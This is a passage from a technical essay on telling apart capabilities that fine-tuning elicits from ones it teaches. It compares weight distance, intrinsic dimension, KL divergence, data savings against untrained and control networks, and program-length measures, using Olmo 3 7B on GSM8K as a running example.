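Dividing the distance by the length of the original list of weights doesn't help. The second network's weights have a length of about 100, so the doubling is a relative move of 0.0001, compared with 0.71 for the first network. Putting every such pair of weights into a standard form before measuring would fix this example, but large networks allow other changes that don't affect the outputs, such as swapping two units in a layer along with their connections. Even in a standard form, moves of equal distance can produce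 different amounts of change in behaviour.

Experiments also suggest that weight distance is a poor guide to behaviour. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much old skill a network loses when it learns a new task. In small image classifiers, three measures of weight change accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in this forgetting. Networks sometimes forgot after small weight changes and kept their old skill after large ones.

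### Random networks that barely move

A distance cutoff also has trouble excluding untrained networks, because a very wide one can learn while its weights hardly move. Take a simplified network whose output for some input is

output = (s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₘwₘ) / √m.

The m weights start at random values of typical size 1, and each s is a fixed +1 or −1. To raise the output by 1, training can move every weight by 1/√m in whichever direction increases the output. Each move adds 1/m to the output, so all m moves together add 1. With a million weights, each one moves by 0.001. The full list of weights moves a distance of 1, but its original length is about 1,000, so the relative change is 0.1%, and it would be smaller in a wider network.

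Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that real networks with standard random weights approach this behaviour as all their layers grow without limit. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call it lazy training. A lazy network behaves throughout training like a linear approximation made at its starting weights w₀:

output(w) ≈ output(w₀) + slope at w₀ × (w − w₀).

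They also show that a model doesn't have to be very wide to be lazy. If its output starts at zero and its designer multiplies the output by a large number α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to change the output by the same amount. This can make nearly any model lazy, so a designer could satisfy a distance cutoff by choosing a large enough α.

Lazy networks learn, but not as well as ordinary ones. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with α set to 10 million. A VGG-11 network classified 61.7% of new photographs correctly, compared with 89.7% under ordinary training. A ResNet scored 56.7%, compared with 91.0%. Chizat and colleagues conclude that the wide networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit.

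Olmo 3 7B's untrained counterpart is therefore very unlikely to learn word problems this way. But guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the lazy networks had clearly learned something from the photographs. Under a distance cutoff, most of that score would count as a capability the random weights already had. The cutoff can include a model that only needs to learn about the hash marks, since gentle tuning on 100 examples moves its weights only a little. A limit loose enough to include that model could still be far too strict for a rescaled copy of it.

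### Counting the directions trained

An evaluator can limit how many weights the trainer may adjust instead of how far they move. The rescaling example doesn't undermine this limit, because a trainer who may change only the second weight, a, can reach the same functions from either version of the two-weight network, although the best learning rate will differ.

The evaluator has to decide before training how many weights may change, because counting the changed weights afterwards can mislead. Some researchers had argued that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same pattern but traced it to bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing few digits. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.008, so an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 is lost in rounding. When they trained in a more precise format, performance was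 the same, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, counted directions of movement instead of individual weights. They chose d random directions r₁ to r_d in the space of weights and trained only how far to go along each:

w = w₀ + z₁r₁ + z₂r₂ + … + z_d r_d.

The starting weights w₀ and the directions stay fixed, so the trainer adjusts only the d numbers z₁ to z_d. The intrinsic dimension of a task for a given network is the smallest d that allows a solution. Li and colleagues counted any result that reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training as a solution.

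One illustration of intrinsic dimension is a list of 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100, where the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten constraints leave 990 independent directions in which a solution can move and remain a solution, so searching along ten random directions is enough to find one. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) generalizes this by defining intrinsic dimension as the total number of weights minus the dimension of the set of solutions.

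All the networks that Li and colleagues measured started from random weights:

| Task | Weights in the network | Random directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 562 | 4 |
| Reading handwritten digits (LeNet, a design suited to images) | 44,426 | 290 |
| Reading handwritten digits (a general design) | 199,210 | 750 |
| Playing the video game Pong from the screen image | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
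| Memorizing random labels for 50,000 digits | 959,610 | 190,000 |

Under a limit of 1,000 directions, an untrained network would therefore count as able to read digits. The last row suggests that the count does track how much information the trainer has to supply. Random labels follow no rule, and the network needed 3.8 trained numbers for each one.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pre-trained models. RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook language model with several hundred million weights, needed 207 directions to learn to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 to judge whether two questions do. The smaller and older BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same tasks.

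Aghajanyan and colleagues then pre-trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 steps. The number of directions kept falling even though pre-training never included the test tasks, as one would expect if pre-training builds general skills that the tasks draw on. However, the measurements do not go back to random weights for every task, because at some early points even full fine-tuning could not beat always giving the most common answer, or training was too unstable to yield a figure. The comparison with an untrained model, which an evaluator would most want, is therefore incomplete.

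The 90% rule also makes the task look easier than it is. If full fine-tuning scores 85% on a yes-or-no test where guessing scores 50%, the threshold is 76.5%, which requires only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

### How many randomly chosen weights are enough

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, avoids that problem by measuring improvement from the model's own starting score. The experimenters choose n individual weights at random, train only those, and calculate

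recovery = (score with n weights trained − score before tuning) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before tuning).

Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In a model the size of Olmo 3 7B, 100 weights are one in every 70 million. The pattern held across several task types and model families, including models trained to reason at length.

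The paper fits a logistic curve to these results, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off at a ceiling. With the number of weights on a logarithmic scale, such a curve can take the form

recovery = 1 / (1 + (n₀/n)ᵏ),

where n₀ is the number of weights that recovers half of the gap and k sets the steepness. As an illustration, take n₀ as 100 and k as 0.64. Ten weights then recover 19% of the gap, 1,000 recover 81%, and 10,000 recover 95%. Going on to a million adds less than five percentage points. The curve has a midpoint, but nothing about the midpoint implies that elicitation ends there and teaching begins.

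To apply such a curve, an evaluator has to convert a target score into recovery, the share of the gap between the scores before and after full fine-tuning. Suppose Olmo 3 7B scored 10% on GSM8K before tuning and 67.6% after full fine-tuning, the latter being the score Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured. A target of 40% would then be 52% recovery, which would take about 110 trained weights on the illustrative curve, and a target of 60% would be 87% recovery, which would take about 1,900. Without a target score, an incapable model can look good because its gap is small. The untrained counterpart reached only 1.1% after tuning, so if it started at zero, it would recover half of its gap by solving about one problem in 180.

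Random selection matters because choosing the weights is itself a way to train, as in Ramanujan and colleagues' image classifier. A trainer who may choose the direction of movement can do even more with a single number. Let the direction run from the untrained counterpart's weights w₀ to those of the tuned Olmo 3 7B:

w = w₀ + z × (w_tuned − w₀).

Setting z, the only adjustable number, to 1 gives a network that scores 67.6% on GSM8K. Any limit on how many numbers can be adjusted must therefore also require the trainer to choose the weights or directions without using knowledge of the task.

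A standard LoRA add-on meets this condition because its layout is fixed before training. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), the smallest kind of LoRA recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning with about 0.03% as many trainable numbers. For Olmo 3 7B, 0.03% of the weights is 2.1 million, far more than the tens of thousands in the NeurIPS paper. That is also enough to train a network to read digits, play Pong or memorize 50,000 random labels, going by Li and colleagues' figures for much smaller untrained networks.

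The effect of a small add-on may depend on the size of the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes substantial gains from a similar LoRA in models with 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning on full solutions to just 29 problems, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also restored much of the reasoning performance of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse. So if a model the size of Olmo 3 7B fails under a strict limit, the ability could be absent, or there could be too little training to bring it out.

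Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that larger pre-trained models tended to need fewer directions. Size had almost no such effect on the untrained networks that Li and colleagues compared. The largest of 20 digit-reading networks had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the number of directions needed varied by a factor of only 1.33. Larger language models therefore probably need fewer directions because of what they learned in pre-training, although the models also differed in their training data and methods.

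A limit on the number of trained weights can admit a model that only has to learn an answer format, and it depends less on how the network is parameterized than a limit on distance does. Whether it excludes untrained networks depends on the task. RoBERTa-Large needed 774 directions to learn to compare questions, and an untrained network could learn to read digits within the same limit. The evaluator therefore has to find out how many directions the untrained counterpart needs for the same task. One trained weight can also carry much more information than another, so *Bits That Count* measures the information a model absorbs.

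### Change in the outputs

Since an evaluator cares about behaviour, it may seem better to ignore the weights and measure how much the outputs change. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives each possible output y a probability p(y), and the tuned model gives it q(y), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as they differ more. Suppose the original model assigns two possible answers a probability of 50% each, while the tuned model assigns them 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. Swapping the models gives 0.37, so the order matters. The evaluator averages the divergence over a reference set of inputs.

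Rescaling or reordering the weights without changing the network's behaviour leaves the average KL divergence at exactly zero. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that this average predicts forgetting much better than weight distance does. They trained small classifiers to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even digit. They then tested how well the classifiers could still recognize pictures of clothing, which the classifiers had learned to do earlier. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models with 3 billion weights, the figure was 71%.

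The training method affected forgetting only through the divergence it produced. Reinforcement learning usually changed the outputs less than supervised fine-tuning and caused less forgetting. But when the experimenters chose the supervised labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

However, a trainer could teach a model something new without making it forget its old skills. To judge whether the divergence works as a cutoff, we need to know how far a model must move to start succeeding.

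Shenfeld and colleagues prove a result that helps here. Among all the output distributions that always succeed, the one closest to the original model keeps the original's correct answers in their existing proportions and drops the rest. If the original succeeds with probability s, every correct answer becomes 1/s times as likely. It follows that the smallest possible divergence is

KL(tuned‖original) = log(1/s).

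A model that already succeeds a fifth of the time needs a divergence of at least 1.6, and one that succeeds once in a million tries needs at least 13.8. An untrained network has a probability of about 10⁻²⁵⁰ of producing a particular 50-token solution, so it would need about 576, or somewhat less if other wordings were accepted. On the task's own inputs, a limit on divergence therefore limits how unlikely success could have been before fine-tuning. Any reasonable limit would keep the untrained network from counting as capable of solving word problems.

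The same formula gives the wrong result in other cases. The model that worked out Beth's cookies correctly but left out the hash marks might write them only once in a million answers. It would then have to move by at least 13.8 to pass the strict scoring program. An untrained digit classifier gives each of the ten digits a probability of about one tenth, so learning to read digits perfectly can take a move of only log 10, or 2.3. A limit high enough to include the cookie model, which clearly has a hidden ability, would also include the untrained classifier.

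### A new skill on rare inputs

Measuring the divergence over general text would make a change of answer format on one kind of problem count for little, but it would also make a new skill on that kind of problem count for little. Suppose a reference set has 100,000 inputs, one of which is a word problem. A tuning run that teaches the model to solve word problems produces a divergence of 14 on that input and zero on the others, for an average of 0.00014. Another run only makes the model's style slightly more formal, which produces a divergence of 0.01 on every input and an average about 70 times as large. A limit of 0.001 would allow the run that taught a new skill and rule out the one that changed the style.

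In practice, training on a narrow task often also affects how a model processes unrelated text, so the first average would probably be somewhat higher. The problem would remain as long as the task is rare in the reference set, as questions about designing a toxic molecule would be. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* describes a similar effect in its own measure, where a pattern that applies only to rare inputs adds little to the average improvement.

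The average also depends on what else is in the reference set. If the evaluator doubles the set by adding text that the tuning did not affect, the average change halves, although the model and the tuning run are the same. Using the largest change instead would prevent this, but a single odd input could then determine the result.

Output distance over general text is more useful for detecting when a trainer has replaced the model, for instance by copying the weights of a tuned Olmo 3 7B into a random network. The compute ratio wouldn't detect this, but the copy would change the network's predictions on almost every piece of English text.

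## Comparing with the cost of training from scratch

A limit on examples, compute or trained weights may exclude the untrained counterpart on one task and admit it on another. To find out which, the evaluator has to train the untrained network as well. The savings measure makes that extra training part of the calculation. The evaluator fixes a target performance, then finds the smallest dataset that brings the pre-trained model to the target and the smallest that brings its untrained counterpart there:

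savings = 1 − (data the pre-trained model needs) / (data the untrained counterpart needs).

If the pre-trained model needs 2,000 solved problems and the untrained one needs 100,000, the savings are 98%. They are 100% if the pre-trained model meets the target without any tuning, zero if pre-training made no difference, and negative if it made the task harder to learn. The same formula works for compute instead of data.

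The untrained counterpart scores zero, because comparing it with itself gives 1 − D/D for any amount of data D. This blocks the trivialization objection, since a random network scores zero even if enough training would bring it to any learnable target. A network pre-trained on random characters should also score close to zero, because the formula ignores how much pre-training it had.

Savings also pass the other checks fairly well. Splitting each document of ten problems into ten documents multiplies both amounts by ten, so their ratio doesn't change. A model that does the sums but omits the hash marks might need 100 examples, and its savings would be at least 99.97%, because Olmo 3 7B's untrained counterpart failed with 395,000.

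The idea comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus's research on memory. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how long he took to relearn them. As *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* explains, savings after a time t are (L − Lₜ)/L, where L is the original learning time and Lₜ the relearning time. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, got similar results from one person who spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them up to 31 days later. Someone who can no longer recite a list may still relearn it in half the time, so savings can reveal a memory that a recall test misses. But Ebbinghaus had studied the same lists before, whereas a language model may never have been trained on the task in pre-training and could learn it quickly for some other reason.

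### Running both sides of the comparison

The evaluator first chooses the target score and the held-out test, then trains both networks on a range of dataset sizes, for instance doubling from 100 examples. At each size, the evaluator searches separately for each network's best learning rate and length of training. The evaluator then estimates how many examples each network needs to reach the target. If the target is 40%, a model that scores 35% with 1,000 examples and 45% with 2,000 reaches it at about 1,400, assuming accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples.

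Searching for each method's learning rate separately matters because using a single rate can reverse the result. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) trained only about 0.1% of GPT-2's weights on images, proteins and strings of bits, leaving the rest unchanged after language pre-training. This worked about as well as training networks in full from scratch. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. Full training from scratch then did better on all four, scoring 77.8% against 66.3% on the CIFAR-10 photographs, for example. The original study's learning rate, 0.001, was just below the rate at which the fully trained networks' performance collapsed.

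The choice of random weights can matter just as much. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier experiment in which training a language model on patterns from cellular automata before any text improved its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 5.4%. When they changed only the scale of the random starting values for the embeddings, the model without the extra stage improved by 9.0% and its disadvantage disappeared. An evaluator should therefore compare against the best-initialized random network available, not the software's default.

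The evaluator also has to decide what the untrained network may learn from. If it may use only task data, it has to learn English from word problems. If any data is allowed, it could follow the route Olmo 3 7B took to 67.6% on GSM8K, which was full pre-training followed by tuning on the MetaMath exercises. Tuning probably accounts for only about 0.006% of the tokens on that route, so starting from the pre-trained model saves at most about 99.99% of the tokens processed, and less if there is a route with fewer tokens. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead compare random and pre-trained networks by program length, but most studies count task data or training steps.

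Often the untrained network never reaches the target. The evaluator can then report only a lower bound:

savings > 1 − (data the pre-trained model needs) / (largest dataset tried from scratch).

Suppose the pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needs 4,000 exercises to reach a target score of 40%. Its counterpart trained from scratch failed to reach that score with 395,000, so pre-training saves more than 98.9% of the exercises. At a target of 67.6%, the pre-trained model may have needed all 395,000 exercises, so the lower bound on savings is zero, even though the two networks' scores are 66.5 points apart. A useful report therefore gives the bound together with the largest dataset tried, the best score from scratch and the settings searched. Reporting savings of 100% would be wrong, because that would mean the pre-trained model needed no data.

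### From English text to Python code

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured something very close to savings at OpenAI. They pre-trained models of many sizes on English text, fine-tuned them on varying amounts of Python code, and trained other models of the same sizes on Python alone. Suppose fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python brings a model to a certain loss. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the additional Python that a model of the same size would have needed to reach that loss from scratch. The scratch model needs D_F + D_T characters in all, so

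savings = 1 − D_F / (D_F + D_T) = D_T / (D_F + D_T).

The measurements fitted a simple formula,

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where N is the number of weights outside the embeddings. For text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 140 million characters, which is roughly 470 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues' own reading of the measured curves for this case is about 1,000 times, so the formula can be off by a factor of two. Savings are 99.8% by the formula and 99.9% by the curves.

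Savings fall as the target gets harder. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises by a factor of only 1.5, so savings drop to 98.6%. Savings are greater for larger models, since multiplying N by ten raises D_T about as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by a hundred.

When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the pre-training text with code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. This makes D_T nearly four times larger for the 40-million-weight model.

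The English text probably contained some Python, which would make the transfer look larger than it was. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, about the amount that would have explained the models' performance before fine-tuning. If stray Python had been the whole explanation, the effective data should have doubled. It rose by a factor of 4.5, so most of the benefit came from the English.

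Pre-training sometimes hurt. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with about a million weights reached a lower loss when trained from scratch than when pre-trained. Some small pre-trained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model their size can use well. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, as if pre-training had hardened the weights. They did not test whether better settings would fix it. When the pre-trained model never reaches the target loss, the savings from pre-training can't be calculated. The formula covers only small datasets, up to a tenth of the amount that brings a model within 1% of its best possible loss.

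Later work has filled some of the gaps. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points out that Hernandez and colleagues studied a single pair of datasets and did not vary the amount of pre-training. It proposes

loss = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E,

where p is the amount of pre-training, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no training removes. G is the "transfer gap", the part that remains however long pre-training goes on. If G is near zero, enough pre-training can replace the task data, and if G is large it cannot. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) fits a law for images that also includes model size. Transfer can also be lopsided. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) finds that how much one domain helps another depends on the direction, so a savings figure for English to Python says little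 about Python to English.

### Object detectors that catch up

In one computer vision case, the savings vanish. Developers used to pre-train almost every object detector on ImageNet. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained detectors with and without this pre-training on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The scores below are average precision, a percentage that reflects both how well a detector finds objects and how accurately it locates them.

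| COCO photographs used for training | Pre-trained on ImageNet | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |

At a target score of 9.3, the pre-trained detector needs at most 1,000 photographs and the detector trained from scratch needs 3,500, so pre-training reduces the number needed by at least 71%. At a target of 25.9, both need about 10,000, so the reduction is close to zero. The 71% figure may be somewhat too high, because He and colleagues mostly used settings chosen for the pre-trained detector. When they tuned the settings for the scratch detector on 1,000 photographs, its score rose from 3.5 to 5.4.

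How much pre-training saves depends on whether the saving is measured in compute or data. With 10,000 photographs, the pre-trained detector reached its score in 60,000 training steps and the scratch detector took 220,000, so pre-training saved 73% of the steps but almost no data. He and colleagues explain that the scratch detector takes longer because it first has to learn to recognize edges and textures. With only 1,000 photographs, the scratch detector fitted those photographs as well as the pre-trained one did but did worse on new ones, and longer training didn't close the gap.

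An evaluator should report savings at several targets, because someone who tested only a high target with plenty of photographs would conclude that the network had learned nothing useful from ImageNet. In materials science, *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) estimates how much data it takes for the advantage of pre-training to disappear. A pre-trained model given 1,000 high-accuracy data points did better than a model trained from scratch on 10,000, a saving of over 90%. Extending the two trend lines suggests that they meet at about 720,000 points for energy predictions and 317,000 for force predictions.

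### Gains from meaningless data

The strongest reason to distrust savings is that they reflect anything that speeds up learning, whether or not it is the capability in question. In the Python result, a model with 40 million weights, pre-trained on English, needed about 99.8% less Python data than it would have if trained from scratch, yet it very probably could not write a working program before fine-tuning.

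Even pre-training on meaningless data can give a model a large head start. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, built documents from 5,000 three-letter strings such as "baa", chosen at random. They generated "summaries" of these documents with simple operations, such as copying the sentence that contains a keyword, and pre-trained a small version of Google's T5 model on the pairs. After fine-tuning on 10,000 real news articles, the model's summaries scored 35.2 for word overlap with human-written summaries, compared with 39.4 for the ordinary pre-trained T5 and 9.9 for a T5 with random starting weights.

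Pre-training on nonsense provided an average of 95% of the usual gain on two of the four benchmarks, and 37% on the other two, which have shorter summaries. Much of the benefit seems to come from learning to copy. When Krishna and colleagues changed two other nonsense tasks so that they no longer required copying, the gain on news articles almost disappeared. A pointer-generator, an older design with a built-in way to copy words, scored 29.7 on the news articles without pre-training.

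*Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (Wu, Li and Liang, 2022) simplified the pre-training further and averaged the results over six tasks, including reading comprehension and translating computer code. Pre-training on Set, a task in which the model only deletes repeated tokens, gave 65% of the benefit of ordinary pre-training. Pre-training on copying the input unchanged gave 46%.

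Wu and colleagues then kept only the mean and spread of each group of weights. For a group with entries −1, 2, 2 and 5, they would draw new random numbers with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.4. This destroyed whatever the individual weights had encoded, but still gave 39% of the benefit. Much of an apparent head start can therefore come from random weights with a better mean and spread, which is another reason to prepare the untrained counterpart carefully.

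These percentages are shares of a gain in score with a fixed dataset, so they don't convert directly into savings in training. Lu and colleagues did count training steps, including on a task that required comparing two strings of five bits and marking the places where they differ. Frozen GPT-2 layers and frozen random layers both learned to do this perfectly, but the random layers took 40 times as many steps. Pre-training on language therefore saved 97.5% of the steps on a task with no words in it. The figure is rough because both networks used the same learning rate.

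### A control trained on unrelated data

The natural reply is to add a third network, with the same architecture, pre-trained on data unrelated to the task. Whatever general benefit pre-training brings, the control should have it too. The total advantage then splits into two factors:

untrained / pre-trained = (untrained / control) × (control / pre-trained),

where each word stands for the data that network needs to reach the target. Suppose the untrained network needs 400,000 exercises, the control 20,000 and the pre-trained model 1,000. The total factor of 400 is then 20 × 20, and savings relative to the control are 95%. If the control needed only 1,250 exercises, the split would be 320 × 1.25. Savings relative to the untrained network would still be 99.75%, but relative to the control they would be just 20%, and almost all of the head start would be general.

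A control can fail because it is less useful in general than the model under study. Lu and colleagues pre-trained one network on recalling strings of bits, which is much closer to the comparison task than English is. That network still took six times as many steps as the language model to learn the comparison task, so the language model saved 83% of the steps. The more likely explanation is that English is more varied and gave the language model more mechanisms that other tasks can use, since English text is unlikely to contain more about comparing bits than bit strings do. If so, the control removed only part of the general benefit.

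A control can also be worse than no pre-training. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) found in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* that models trained on random strings before English ended with a higher loss than models trained on English from the start. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* that training a model with 3 billion weights on the Set task before pre-training lowered its average benchmark score by 7.2 points, although the task had been very helpful in Wu and colleagues' small models. A harmful control needs more data than the untrained network, so it exaggerates the pre-trained model's advantage. The evaluator should run both the control and the untrained network, and compare the pre-trained model with whichever needs less data.

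Researchers disagree about how much training unrelated data can save. Hu and colleagues trained models on strings of matching brackets before English. In their example, 500 steps on brackets and 6,000 on English match 10,000 on English alone. Counting the bracket steps, the savings formula gives 1 − 6,500/10,000, or 35%. Their largest model, with a billion weights, needed 33% fewer tokens. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests, a 3-billion-weight model that began with brackets scored slightly higher after 63 billion tokens of text than an ordinary model did after 84 billion, a saving of about 24%. Starting with the same number of steps on ordinary text brought almost no gain, so extra steps alone do not explain the saving.

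When Stern and colleagues gave each method the same total compute, brackets never produced a lower loss than ordinary text. When they added brackets to a fixed amount of text, the brackets helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but no longer helped at a billion if the untrained model had good starting weights. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured benchmark scores instead of loss and did not vary the starting weights, so part of their gain could reflect a weak baseline. Their gain also depended on the text that followed, and it was zero for the 3-billion-weight model when that text was the pre-training mixture used for Olmo 3.

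Correcting for a general head start of a quarter or a third would barely reduce savings of 99.8%, a factor of about 470. But those studies concern learning English from a large amount of text. Evaluators tune on small datasets, where Krishna and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Stern and colleagues found that unrelated data helps. The control therefore matters most in the tests that evaluators run.

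For GSM8K, a control trained on brackets would show whether Olmo 3 7B's advantage goes beyond a general facility with sequences, but the control would not have learned what words like "dozen" mean. A better control would be trained on everything in Olmo's training data except the mathematics. Training it would take about as much compute as training Olmo, and removing the 152 billion tokens of mathematical web pages would still leave sums in recipes and news reports. Developers could instead train a much smaller pair of models, with and without the mathematics, if they assume that the result holds at full size. Savings relative to such a control would come from the mathematics in pre-training, but they could arise even if the model had learned multiplication tables and not how to turn a word problem into a calculation.

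## Counting the information the trainer supplies

Leibniz's argument about the marble depended on how much of Hercules came from the stone and how much from the sculptor. In fine-tuning, the trainer is the sculptor, and examples, compute, distance and savings are all indirect estimates of the trainer's share. A more direct approach is to count the bits of information about the task that the trainer adds, and to credit the original model only with the rest. For instance, to copy the weights of a tuned Olmo 3 7B into a random network, the trainer has to supply about 112 billion bits, 16 for each of 7 billion weights.

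### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure this information by the length of a computer program. In their definition, a task T consists of the possible inputs, the possible outputs, a probability for each input and a rule that scores each output. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score is its average over the inputs, and δ is the target performance. The complexity of the task is

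C(T_δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ,

where the program has to contain everything it uses. If the program may also read a model's weights θ at no cost, the shortest length becomes the conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ). The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

Suppose the shortest self-contained program that solves 60% of word problems is a billion bits long, and that access to a model shortens it to 5 million bits. The model then contains 995 million bits about the task, and the trainer has to supply the other 5 million.

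The idea extends the work of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who in 1965 measured the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. No general method can compute this length, so an experimenter can only write a program that works and report its length as an upper bound.

### Turning fine-tuning into a program

To get real numbers, Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits in a Python script and in any data or trained weights it loads. They don't count Python's libraries, so someone could cheat by hiding the whole solution in a library.

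The shortest of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs put a few solved examples in the prompt, and somewhat longer ones train the model on examples before testing it. Both kinds of program have to contain the examples, but the model can help compress them. Arithmetic coding uses −log₂ p bits to encode a token to which the model assigns probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. A program that trains the model decompresses one batch of examples, trains on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their largest dataset, the 395,000 MetaMath exercises, at about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per exercise.

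Their longest programs store a trained add-on, or adapter, instead of the data used to train it. At 16 bits per number, the smallest LoRA adapter for one grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes 131,072 bits. A variant called Bayesian LoRA also learns how precisely to store each number, so it can take fewer bits.

Program length measures a limit of 1,000 examples and a limit of 1,000 trained weights in the same unit, bits, so the two can be compared. Irrelevant changes also barely affect it. For example, splitting a document of ten problems into ten documents adds almost no bits. Rescaling a network's weights by a simple rule leaves the shortest program about the same length, because a line or two of code can undo the change.

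### Program lengths for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

The results below are for models at the end of pre-training. SmolLM3 is an open model with 3 billion weights. IFEval tests whether a model follows rules that a program can check, such as "do not use commas".

| Model | Task | Score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 bits |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits |
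| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | about 5 million bits |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 68.5% | about 25 million bits |
| Olmo 3 7B | English to French | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 bits |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% | about 50 billion bits |

The first program is the length of 545 characters of plain text, and most of it is ordinary code. The script that adds examples to a prompt takes 3,704 bits, and the one that trains on examples takes 2,832. Depending on which script produced the 72.2%, that leaves 654 or 1,526 bits for the examples themselves. It's hard to see how so few bits could teach a model arithmetic, so nearly all of the skill must have come from the pre-trained weights. Going from 72.2% to 78.4% took more than 250 times as many bits as the entire first program.

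None of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried raised an untrained Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. On IFEval, the untrained model reached 26.6%, probably because nonsense text can satisfy some of the instructions, such as avoiding commas. A model with random weights can therefore pass a target of 25% on IFEval.

The upper bound of 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 is very loose. It amounts to about 16 bits for each of the model's 3 billion weights, so the program almost certainly stores a complete tuned copy of the model. The training data take only 30 million bits, and together with the training settings they determine the tuned weights. A program that contained the data and repeated the training exactly would reach the same score with less than a thousandth of the length.

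Post-training makes the programs much shorter. For the final, post-trained versions of both models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improve scores only slightly. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program about 500 times that long to reach its best GSM8K score. SmolLM3's best score also rose after post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes what the model learned in pre-training easier to access.

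Teaching a model a skill would also shorten the programs, since the model would then need little further information to use it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both developers' post-training data included material from the GSM8K training set. The finished Olmo 3 7B had also been midtrained on mathematics and code. The short programs are therefore good evidence of what a user could bring out of the finished model, but much weaker evidence of what the pre-trained network could already do.

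### Why random weights contain almost no information about a task

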